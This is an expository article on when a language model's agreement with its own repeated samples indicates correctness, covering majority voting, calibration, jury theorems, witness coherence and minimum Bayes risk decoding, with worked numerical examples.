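# When a Model's Agreement With Itself Tracks Correctness and When It Does Not

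## Sampling a model many times and measuring its agreement

A large language model's output is partly random, so ten runs on the same question can produce ten different answers, or the same answer ten times. The degree to which the answers match is the model's agreement with itself. Engineers use it to choose an answer, by returning the most common one, and to estimate how far to trust that answer. More recently, they have begun to reward models for agreement during training. All three uses rely on frequent answers being more likely to be correct than rare ones. This is sometimes true, but to say when, we first need to know what distribution the samples come from and what counting them measures.

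### From tokens to answers

A model works in tokens, which are pieces of text often three or four characters long. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) converts these logits to probabilities by dividing each one by a number τ, raising e to the result, and rescaling the values so that they sum to one. The program draws one token at random from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A complete answer drawn this way is called a sample. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A fixed model and a fixed prompt therefore define a probability for every possible answer.

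The number τ is the temperature. Low temperatures sharpen the distribution and high ones flatten it. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. At zero, as *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes, all the probability falls on the top-scoring token and the model becomes deterministic, which is called greedy decoding. Ten runs then give the same answer whether or not it is correct, so their agreement is not evidence of correctness.

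A model's agreement with itself depends on the sampling temperature, so an agreement figure applies only to the setting at which it was measured. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each of 296 forecasting questions from Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model for predicting news events, at ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the average share of answers in the largest group of matching answers fell from 66% to 30%, while the accuracy of individual answers stayed near 37%. Users cannot always choose the temperature. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message in which GPT-5 mini rejects a temperature of 0.2 and accepts only the default of 1.

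Counting answers requires deciding which ones are the same. This is easy for arithmetic, where a short script can extract the number that follows "The answer is". Free text is harder because exact matching would count "The FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups answers by two-way entailment, meaning that each answer implies the other, given the question. A second, smaller model tests for this. When the researchers labelled 300 outputs by hand, the model's classifications were correct for 92.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about given passages. More recent variants such as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) skip the entailment test and group answers by the distance between their numerical representations.

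Every method of measuring agreement needs a rule for deciding which answers count as the same. In one example from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), a model was asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. It sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", and the procedure wrongly recorded this as uncertainty. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) states the point more generally by treating a model together with a grouping rule as a classifier. The probability of a class is the total probability of all the strings the rule puts in it, so applying a different rule to the same model produces a different classifier.

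### Ten samples of one question

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times, as follows.

| Answer as written | Times | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 3 | Sydney |
| Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| The capital is Canberra | 2 | Canberra |
| Melbourne | 1 | Melbourne |

Six of the ten answers are Canberra when they are grouped by meaning. The agreement rate, the share of samples that give the most common answer, is then 0.6, and the majority vote returns Canberra. (A majority vote returns the most common answer even if it has less than half of the samples.) Grouping by exact wording splits the Canberra answers, so the vote returns the wrong answer, Sydney, which has three.

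Entropy measures how spread out the samples are. The formula is H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each distinct answer's share of the samples. Entropy is zero if all samples coincide and grows as they scatter. It is 1.56 over the five wordings and 0.90 over the three meanings, and the latter is called the semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues, who introduced semantic entropy, add up the probabilities that the model assigns to the sampled strings. Farquhar and colleagues also offer a version that counts samples, as above, for models whose probabilities are unavailable, and they found that it performs about as well.

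The agreement rate depends only on the size of the largest group of matching answers, while entropy depends on the sizes of all the groups. If six of ten samples give the same answer, the agreement rate is 0.6 whether the other four match each other or all differ, but the entropy is 0.67 in the first case and 1.23 in the second.

Ten samples also give only rough estimates of these quantities. If the model's true probability of answering Canberra is 0.6, Canberra's share in a batch of ten has a standard deviation of about 0.15, and Sydney could quite possibly win the vote. As the number of samples grows, the winner of the vote converges to the modal answer, the one the model is most likely to give.

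### Majority voting

The practice goes back to Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They called the method self-consistency, a term other researchers also use for the agreement rate itself. They prompted the model with worked examples so that it would write out its reasoning before its answer (a chain of thought), and sampled many such chains instead of taking the single greedy one. They then discarded the reasoning and returned the most frequent final answer.

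Voting relies on the idea that a hard problem usually has several routes to its one right answer, whereas mistakes lead to many different answers. In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. The greedy chain left out the last 15 miles and got 40. One sampled chain computed 60 − 20 − 15 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Wang and colleagues offered this convergence as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it was that voting worked.

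Voting over samples substantially improved accuracy on the larger models of the time. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and OpenAI's code-davinci-002 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of common knowledge, PaLM rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The smaller UL2-20B rose only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K, and it scored zero with and without the vote on a task of joining the last letters of four words. The baseline in all these comparisons is greedy decoding, so they partly measure the difference between one deterministic answer and a pool of random ones.

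The researchers also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to the whole chain, adjusted for length. PaLM then scored 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than with a plain count. The model gave right and wrong chains almost equal probabilities, so the weights added little useful information beyond how often each answer came up.

Voting helps later models less on such tests. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that 15 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98% to 99.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With 20 samples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points on HotpotQA, or one of the 250 questions tested. (Loo had a second model pick the most consistent answer rather than strictly counting votes.) These are ceiling effects, so they are little evidence about how voting performs on hard problems. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points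 out a different limit there. If the model's most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to select it.

### Calibration and ranking

The agreement rate can also serve as a confidence score, a number that should be higher for answers more likely to be right. Such a score can meet either of two standards without meeting the other.

The first is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it this way: among all answers with confidence p, a share p is correct. Of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure departures from this, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error:

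ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy of bin b − mean confidence of bin b|

The second standard is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which Sarfati and colleagues explain as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher score. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

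Suppose a model answers twenty questions. On ten of them every sample agrees, and the voted answer is right nine times. On the other ten the agreement rate is 0.8, and the voted answer is right once. The ten correct and ten incorrect answers form 100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher agreement rate in 81 pairs, the same rate in 18 and the lower rate in one. Counting each tie as half a win gives an AUROC of 0.90, so agreement ranks the answers very well. But calibration is very poor, with an ECE of ½ × |0.9 − 1.0| + ½ × |0.1 − 0.8| = 0.40, mostly because answers with an agreement rate of 0.8 are right only 10% of the time.

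Relabelling the confidence scores corrects the calibration error. Replacing 1.0 with 0.9 and 0.8 with 0.1 reduces the ECE to zero and leaves the AUROC at 0.90, because the order has not changed. Finding the right labels, however, requires questions with known answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which every answer gets the same confidence, equal to overall accuracy. If all twenty answers here get 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which means it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

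In practice, two scores can also rank answers about equally well but differ in calibration. Sarfati and colleagues compared their forecasting model's verbal confidence with the output of a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.758 for verbal confidence and 0.756 for the classifier, but the ECEs were 0.093 and 0.044.

When a score ranks correct answers only weakly above wrong ones, using it to filter out errors also discards many correct answers, even if the score is well calibrated. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71 could cut the error rate from 25% to 5% only by discarding 52% of the correct answers.

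### Three questions about the same samples

"Does self-consistency work?" is therefore at least three questions. Does voting raise average accuracy? Is the voted answer more likely to be right when the agreement rate is higher? Does the agreement rate equal the probability that the voted answer is right?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. In the twenty-question example, if the remaining fifth of the samples is right on the nine questions where an 0.8 majority is wrong, a single random sample is correct 58% of the time on average and the vote is correct 50% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy here, even though the agreement rate ranks the questions very well. If a model instead gives the right answer in 60% of its samples on every question, the vote is almost always right with enough samples, a gain of nearly 40 points. But the agreement rate is 0.6 on every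 question, so it cannot rank them, and it greatly understates the vote's chance of being right.

Wang and colleagues conflated ranking with calibration. They observed that on GSM8K the share of samples behind the voted answer correlates strongly with accuracy, and concluded that the method provides "improved calibration". That correlation is evidence about how well the share ranks answers, but calibration requires the share to match the accuracy, and whether it does varies from model to model.

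*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) separates the questions and tests only ranking, partly because the agreement rate takes few values when there are few samples. With two samples, it can only be 0.5 or 1. Across three open reasoning models and 17 tasks, the agreement rate's AUROC with eight samples averaged 0.79 in mathematics and 0.71 in the humanities. The grouping rule also affects ranking. Farquhar and colleagues obtained an average AUROC of 0.79 with semantic entropy and 0.69 with entropy computed without grouping, across 30 combinations of model and task.

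### Agreement between what and what

The methods so far keep the prompt and the model fixed and vary only the random draw, so they catch errors that change from draw to draw. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. They set aside errors that a model repeats every time, because repeated sampling cannot expose them.

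One can also vary something other than the random sample, such as the wording of the question. *Self-Consistency & Contradiction*, an annotated reading list, distinguishes self-consistency as a voting method from self-consistency as a property, which a model has if it gives compatible answers to paraphrases of the same question. Gains from voting do not show that a model has this property. A model might answer "Sydney" to one wording in nine samples of ten and "Canberra" to another wording in nine of ten, so each prompt would have an agreement rate of 0.9 even though the answers conflict.

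Agreement across models is a separate kind of agreement, since the models may differ in their training data, size and methods. What is varied also affects the accuracy of a vote. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that Google's LaMDA-137B scored 17.1% with a single greedy chain. It scored 19.2% with a vote over 40 reorderings of the examples in the prompt, each decoded greedily, and 27.7% with a vote over 40 samples from one unchanged prompt. Votes that pooled several models also did much worse than repeated sampling from one model.

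## What a vote among one model's samples can establish

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the jury theorem, the standard argument for trusting a majority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group that votes between two answers, one of them correct. Each member is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

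The theorem rests mainly on the law of large numbers. In a large group, the share of correct votes is usually close to p, so if p is 0.6, the correct answer usually wins a majority. List and Goodin (2001) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy* that for p = 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters, 93% with 51 and 98% with 101. By the same arithmetic, if p is 0.4, a majority of 101 voters is wrong 98% of the time.

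### More than two answers

Most questions have more than two possible answers, and List and Goodin extended the theorem to cover them. They proved that the most common answer in the vote converges to the correct one if the correct answer is more probable than each individual wrong answer, even if its probability is one half or less.

A group can therefore be nearly always right even when each voter is usually wrong. In one of their examples, each voter picks the correct answer with probability 0.3 and four wrong answers with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The correct answer wins outright 36% of the time with 11 votes, 81% with 101 and 98% with 301. It wins because the wrong votes, though more than twice as numerous on average, are split among four answers. The accuracy of single samples does not determine the accuracy of the vote. If 0.4 of the probability fell on a single wrong answer,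 the vote would converge to that answer, although each voter would still be right 30% of the time.

The number of votes needed for the correct answer to win reliably depends on its lead over its closest rival. List and Goodin find that when the correct answer has probability 0.34 and two others have 0.33 each, it wins only 49% of the time even with 1,001 votes. Karge (2026) gives a bound in *Bridging Dependence*. With n independent votes among m answers, if the correct one leads every other by at least Δ, the chance that it fails to win is at most (m − 1) × e^(−nΔ²/2). This worst-case bound is loose. In the five-answer example, where the lead is 0.1, it requires about 1,060 votes to guarantee a 98% chance of winning, but 301 votes are actually enough. Because Δ is squared, halving the lead roughly quadruples the number of samples needed. The Google researchers who introduced majority voting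 for language models drew 40 samples per question, too few to pick the correct answer reliably when the lead is this small.

### Are samples independent voters?

When people vote, the premise that usually fails is independence. Even jurors who never speak to one another hear the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead all of them. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that Condorcet's premise requires the truth to be the latest common cause of the votes. In a courtroom, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence the jurors share, so that evidence is the latest common cause.

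With samples from one model the premise holds exactly, as Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out. The program draws every answer from the same distribution with fresh randomness, so once the prompt, the model and the settings are fixed, one draw has no influence on the next. A change of model version between draws would break this. (Votes that pool different models face a separate problem, which is that the models' errors correlate.)

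The theorem's other premise is harder to satisfy. It requires the correct answer to be the most probable one on the particular question, and a model that is right on most questions will not meet this condition on all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, making votes independent requires holding fixed everything that influences them jointly, but some of those shared influences are misleading and make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability justifies both of Condorcet's premises.

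A language model shows this tension unusually clearly. On a fixed question, its samples are independent, but the model may be worse than chance. Averaged over all the questions it might face, the model may be better than chance, but its samples are no longer independent, because a wrong first sample suggests that the question is misleading and that the second sample will probably be wrong too.

One cannot calculate the accuracy of a vote by using a model's benchmark score as p in the theorem, because the score is an average and p can vary between questions. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of two-answer questions on which single answers are right 70% of the time on average. If p is 0.7 on every question, a vote among 14 samples is right 94% of the time. If p is 0.51 on half of the questions and 0.89 on the rest, the vote is right 76% of the time.

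### Two ways for the vote to be wrong

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of drawing too few samples from the effect of a model that favors the wrong answer. The paper studies models trained on their own votes, but its analysis applies to any vote. In its setup, a question has two possible answers and the model draws an odd number m of samples, each correct with probability ρ. The model's most probable answer is correct if ρ is above one half and wrong if ρ is below one half.

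Let V be the probability that the vote returns the answer that is *not* modal, through bad luck in the draw. Then:

- if the modal answer is correct, the vote is wrong with probability V;
- if the modal answer is wrong, the vote is wrong with probability 1 − V.

V shrinks exponentially as the number of samples grows:

V ≤ e^(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

With ρ = 0.8 and 15 samples, the bound on the chance that the vote is wrong is 6.7%, and the exact chance is 0.4%. With ρ = 0.2, V is the same because ρ is equally far from one half, but the vote is wrong 99.6% of the time. A single sample would be right 20% of the time, but in a vote the incorrect samples almost always outnumber the correct ones.

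Let α be the share of questions in a set on which the modal answer is wrong. If ρ is at least γ away from one half on every question, the average error of the vote lies within e^(−2mγ²) of α. Drawing more samples shrinks the exponential term but does not change α. Wang and colleagues add that α generally cannot be identified without outside information, because a decisive majority looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

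The division is the same with more than two answers, except that how fast sampling error disappears depends on the modal answer's lead over the runner-up.

### What a margin is worth

Suppose for a moment that p is known for the question at hand, and that the winning answer has a votes and the losing one b. Either the larger side is correct, which has a probability proportional to p^a × (1 − p)^b, or the smaller side is, which has a probability proportional to p^b × (1 − p)^a. Dividing the first expression by the sum of the two, and writing d for the margin a − b, gives

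P(majority is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d)

Sasahara and colleagues apply the formula to 14 votes at p = 0.7. Before anyone counts the votes, the majority has a 0.938 chance of being right. After an 8 to 6 split, the margin is two and the chance falls to 1/(1 + (3/7)²) = 0.845. After a 10 to 4 split, it would be 0.994.

The formula contains only the margin, so 8 to 6, 2 to 0 and 101 to 99 all give 0.845. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, find this feature of the jury theorem embarrassing, since a landslide seems better evidence than a near tie in a huge electorate. They propose inferring the voters' competence, p, from the result. If 60% of a large electorate backs one of two options, and the voters are independent and equally competent, then p must be close to 0.6 or 0.4. The count does not show which, so one has to decide on other grounds whether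 such voters are more plausibly right 60% or 40% of the time on a matter of this kind.

Anyone who votes over a model's samples also doesn't know p for the individual question. Using the winner's share of the votes as p assumes that the modal answer is correct, which is what the vote was supposed to test. After an 8 to 6 vote, the share is 0.571 and the formula returns 0.64. After 80 to 60, the share is still 0.571, but the margin has grown from 2 to 20 and the formula returns 0.997. The additional samples make it nearly certain which answer is modal, but they don't show that this answer is correct. If p is 0.3, an 8 to 6 split is exactly as likely as it is when p is 0.7, but the majority is right with probability 0.155.

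### Ordinary questions and traps

Suppose a model faces questions that each have two possible answers. It gives the correct answer with probability 0.8 on 70% of them, the ordinary questions, and with probability 0.2 on the other 30%, the traps. Nothing marks a question as ordinary or a trap.

A single sample is right 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the time. A vote of three is right 66% of the time, and a vote of 15 just under 70%. Unlimited voting gets exactly 70%, because it is right on every ordinary question and wrong on every trap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* includes a version of the theorem with this kind of ceiling. If favourable circumstances are at least as common as equally strong misleading ones, larger groups do better, but their accuracy levels off at the probability that the circumstances are favourable plus half the probability that they are neutral.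 If 70% of the questions were traps, voting would lower accuracy from 38% for one sample to 30% for an unlimited vote.

Voting therefore raises accuracy by eight points here, but the agreement rate doesn't help identify which answers to trust, because it settles near 0.8 on both kinds of question. Even when all 15 samples agree, the chance that the answer is right is still 70%, whereas the margin formula with p = 0.8 would put it above 99.9999%.

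Agreement becomes informative when its level on the traps differs from its level on the ordinary questions. Suppose the model answers a trap correctly with probability 0.4, so that its agreement on traps settles near 0.6. Unlimited voting is still right on 70% of the questions, but now the right answers all have agreement near 0.8 and the wrong ones near 0.6. With only 15 samples, agreement separates right answers from wrong ones less sharply but is still useful. The table gives the chance that the majority is right after three possible splits, with the ordinary questions unchanged throughout.

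| Chance of a correct sample on a trap | One sample | Unlimited vote | After 9 to 6 | After 12 to 3 | After 15 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 68% | 70% | 44% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 70% | 69% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 59% | 70% | 97% | 82% | 29% |

In the bottom row, the traps attract more agreement than the ordinary questions do, so a narrow vote is nearly always right and a unanimous one is usually wrong. Goodin and Estlund give a political example of suspicious near-unanimity. In 1964 the United States Senate passed the Gulf of Tonkin resolution by 88 to 2, or about 98% of the votes cast. It is hard to believe that senators were either 98% reliable or only 2% reliable on the matter. Goodin and Estlund suggest it is more plausible that the senators all relied on one biased source, President Johnson's fabrications. A misconception common in a model's training text could similarly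 lead its samples to agree on a wrong answer.

The accuracy of the unlimited vote is the same in all three rows, so it can't be used to tell which row a model is in. That depends on how often each level of agreement occurs when the modal answer is right and when it is wrong. The idea behind majority voting, that correct reasoning converges while mistakes scatter, in effect assumes the top row. Testing that assumption requires a set of questions with known answers, not just more samples. The result applies to new questions only to the extent that they contain a similar mix of traps.

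### Agreeing witnesses

Philosophers have long debated a similar problem, which is when the agreement of doubtful witnesses should convince anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes a 1946 passage by the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, in which several rather unreliable people independently tell the same story. Each report alone may add little, but together they can make the story highly probable, because a false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories. Lewis compared chance agreement among false witnesses to drawing the one white marble from a large lot several times in a row.

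Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, makes the two conditions behind this reasoning precise. Individual credibility requires that each report, taken alone, raise the probability of what it asserts. Conditional independence requires that, once we know whether the claim is true, hearing one witness does not change what we expect the other to say.

When both conditions hold, the effect of agreement is easy to calculate. Suppose each witness is twice as likely to make a claim if it is true as if it is false. Each report then doubles the odds that the claim is true. A claim that starts with a probability of 1% reaches 24% after five agreeing reports and 91% after ten. If each witness is equally likely to make the claim whether or not it is true, the probability stays at 1% however many witnesses agree.

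Laurence BonJour had denied that the first condition was necessary, holding that enough agreement among independent witnesses would establish their story even if no single report had any credibility. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally, proved that this is false if independence means conditional independence. Huemer later rejected the conditions used in the proof and showed that other readings of them leave room for BonJour's position, and Ted Poston has argued that the result is a product of the probabilistic framework. This dispute matters little for language models because a single sample from a capable model usually carries some evidence, so the main concern is the independence condition.

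Ten samples are independent *given the question and the model*, but Lewis's witnesses have to be independent given only the *truth of the claim*, and the samples are not. In the original example, with traps at 0.2, a sample is wrong 38% of the time. If the first sample is wrong, the second is wrong 58% of the time, because the first error makes it more likely that the question is a trap. If we assume that the question is a trap, the samples are independent again, but individual credibility fails, since each sample now points away from the truth and their agreement compounds the error. The marble comparison also fails on such questions. Lewis's false witness chooses among countless stories, but if a model's wrong answers to a question about Australia's capital are nearly all "Sydney", it is no great coincidence when five of them match.

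How we record the testimony also matters. Olsson, and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in work from 2003, represent it as an ordered list of what the witnesses assert, so that ten reports of one claim remain distinct from a single report, whereas a set would merge them. The list is the right record for witnesses who meet both conditions, because each further report strengthens the case, but it exaggerates the evidence when witnesses copy one another. Olsson cites a proof by Alvin Goldman that adding pure copyists does not change the probability of what they say.

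### Several copies of one newspaper

In remark 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein illustrates this kind of empty confirmation with someone who tries to check a remembered timetable against a mental image of the same timetable. According to *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*, the point is that justification has to appeal to something independent, and this person resembles a reader who buys several copies of one newspaper to confirm a headline.

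A model's samples are like copies of one newspaper in that they all come from the same source, in this case a single distribution. If that distribution favours a false answer, further samples will repeat it, as further copies repeat a false headline. The comparison is exact at temperature zero, where every run returns the same text.

At higher temperatures, the comparison to a second copy of the same newspaper is too harsh. A second copy adds nothing, but a second sample can differ from the first, and comparing many samples shows which answer the model is most likely to give and by what margin. In the example with traps at 0.2, that comparison raised accuracy from 62% to 70%. The samples are more like copies from a faulty press that misprints different words in each one. A reader with enough copies can work out what the editors meant to print, but needs another source, or at least a record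 of how often the paper's past stories were true, to find out whether the story is true.

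## Choosing the answer with the lowest expected loss (minimum Bayes risk)

Repeated sampling can establish which answer a model is most likely to give, but that is not always the best answer to return. A vote ignores how close answers are to one another, so it treats 20 and 21 as disagreeing just as much as 10 and 21. Voting also fails for long translations, because two samples almost never match word for word. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding handles both cases by replacing matching with a loss, a number measuring how bad it is to return one answer when another is right. It returns the answer with the lowest expected loss.

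### The procedure

*It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) sets out the separate choices the method involves.

1. Collect the answers that could be returned, usually by sampling the model. This is the candidate set.
2. Draw samples to stand in for the possible right answers. This is the evidence set, and often the same samples serve as both sets.
3. Choose a loss L(y, y′), the cost of returning y′ when the right answer is y.
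4. For each candidate, average the loss over the n samples in the evidence set: R(y′) ≈ (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, y′). The average is a Monte Carlo estimate (one made from random draws) of the candidate's risk, or expected loss.
5. Return the candidate with the lowest risk.

Computing the exact risk would mean weighting the loss by the model's probability for every possible text, and there are far too many texts to enumerate. Many papers maximise a utility, such as similarity, instead of minimising a loss, which is equivalent. Using separate sets of texts for the candidates and the evidence can help, because the evidence should represent the whole distribution, while the candidates only need to be good. With or without separate sets, the calculation treats the model's probability for each answer as the chance that the answer is right, and the procedure doesn't test this assumption.

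The rule comes from statistical decision theory, and Bertsch and colleagues cite a 1977 statistics text by Bickel and Doksum for it. Speech researchers adopted it, and *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) cites one of their papers, *Minimum Bayes-risk automatic speech recognition*. Shankar Kumar and William Byrne brought it to machine translation in the early 2000s.

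Majority voting is the special case in which the loss is 0 if two final answers match and 1 if they don't. A candidate's risk is then the share of samples that differ from it, so the most common answer has the lowest risk, and that risk equals one minus the agreement rate. The rule for grouping answers is part of the loss because it determines which answers match. Bertsch and colleagues use this equivalence to explain why, in the Google paper that introduced self-consistency, voting worked better over random samples than over the output of beam search, a procedure that looks for high-probability texts. Random samples, unlike beam search outputs, give a fair estimate of each answer's probability.

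### One distribution, three best answers

Suppose a model answers a numerical question with 10 (probability 0.4), 20 (probability 0.3) or 21 (probability 0.3). The table gives the expected loss of four possible replies under three loss functions.

| Reply | Zero-one loss | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **0.6** | 6.3 | 66.3 |
| 16.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | **26.6** |
| 20 | 0.7 | **4.3** | 40.3 |
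| 21 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 48.7 |

Under zero-one loss, the best reply is 10, the most common answer. Under absolute error, it is 20, the median, which has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.3, compared with 6.3 for 10. Under squared error, it is the mean, 16.3, which the model never gives, so a program that can only return one of its samples would return 20.

"The consensus answer" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a loss, and the right loss depends on what the answer is for. If the number opens a combination lock, a near miss is useless and 10 is the best guess. If it is the number of chairs to put out for a meeting, 20 is more sensible because the model puts 60% of its probability on 20 or 21, even though 20 alone is no more likely than 10 to be exactly right.

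### Averaging repeated guesses

People can improve their own numerical estimates by guessing twice and averaging the guesses. *Measuring the crowd within again*, a pre-registered replication study, describes Vul and Pashler's original 2008 experiment, in which participants answered eight general knowledge questions and then, without warning, had to make a second, different guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The benefit was larger in a second group, who made the second guess three weeks later, presumably because their two guesses were more independent. Psychologists still dispute how to measure this effect and how robust it is, according to *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*.

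The arithmetic behind averaging is simple. If a model's guesses have mean μ and variance σ², and the truth is t, then the average of n independent guesses has an expected squared error of

(μ − t)² + σ²/n

In the example above, with a true value of 20, the expected squared error is 40.3 for one guess and 16.4 for the average of ten, and it approaches 13.7 as the number of guesses grows. More samples shrink only the second term. The first comes from the model's bias on the question, which all its guesses share. This is why *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates. Averaging is still safer than voting in one respect, because it never raises the expected squared error, whereas voting can lower accuracy.

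Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025), in *Probing LLM World Models*, tested several ways of combining guesses on ten models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They used 15 questions about how many marbles, sweets or coins fill a container, 15 about figures such as Tesla's revenue in early 2024, and 51 about Kamala Harris's share of the 2024 presidential vote in each state and Washington, D.C. They drew 30 chains of thought per question at temperature 1 and compared the median, the most common answer and the mean with a single greedy answer. They also gave the container questions to 230 students and used an average of 65 responses per question. The table shows the average error on the container questions as a multiple of the true value, so 1.00 means an error as large as the true value.

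| Who guessed | Median | Most common | Mean | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.91 | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.49 | 1.07 | 3.12 | 6.55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1,587.59 | 16.82 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.29 | 1.04 |

The median had the lowest error for all ten models on these questions, though for GPT-4 the differences are well within the margin of error. Two cases show why the other rules fail. When asked how many marbles fill a measuring cup, Mixtral 8x7B gave 30 different answers between 0 and 73,384. No answer was most common and the mean was far too high, but the median was 81 and the correct answer was 62. When asked about Tesla's revenue, Mistral 7B answered "0" in nine of 30 samples because it treated the question as unanswerable, and nine matching answers can be enough to win a vote when the rest are scattered.

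Some of the median's advantage arises because Chuang and colleagues measured absolute error relative to the true value, and the median minimises expected absolute error. Extreme outliers account for much of its lead over the mean. On the election questions, where sensible answers lie between 0 and 100, the mean did at least as well as the median for eight of the ten models.

The election forecasts also show that the median cannot correct a bias shared across samples. Donald Trump won 312 electoral votes. Llama 2 7B's median forecasts gave him 194, which was closer than the 148 from the most common answers but still a clear defeat. The samples consistently leaned towards the Democrats, so the median did too. In a supplementary test on the 2025 German election, the models did worse and the median helped less consistently.

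Combining answers also helps newer models. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) ran 960 prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompts covered five rough estimates of large quantities and three questions about anonymised financial data. Combining answers from one model or from all three cut the mean percentage error by up to 37 percentage points. Eight tasks are too few to estimate the typical gain.

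For averaging to help, the guesses must vary and be drawn separately. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021) had people estimate the number of asterisks on a screen. After 12 practice trials with feedback, participants were much more accurate but gave nearly the same number every time, so averaging their own guesses no longer helped, though averaging across people still did. Asking a model for five estimates in one reply is not equivalent to drawing five samples, because each estimate depends on the ones before it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested that format and found that it did not uniformly reduce bias.

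### When the similarity metric is wrong

For open-ended text, the loss usually comes from an automatic metric that scores how similar two texts are. BLEU counts shared word sequences and chrF counts shared character sequences, while COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings of translations. MBR selects whatever the metric scores highly, even when the metric is wrong. Bertsch and colleagues cite findings that MBR with BLEU tends to select short sentences, and that MBR with COMET produces more errors in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to them.

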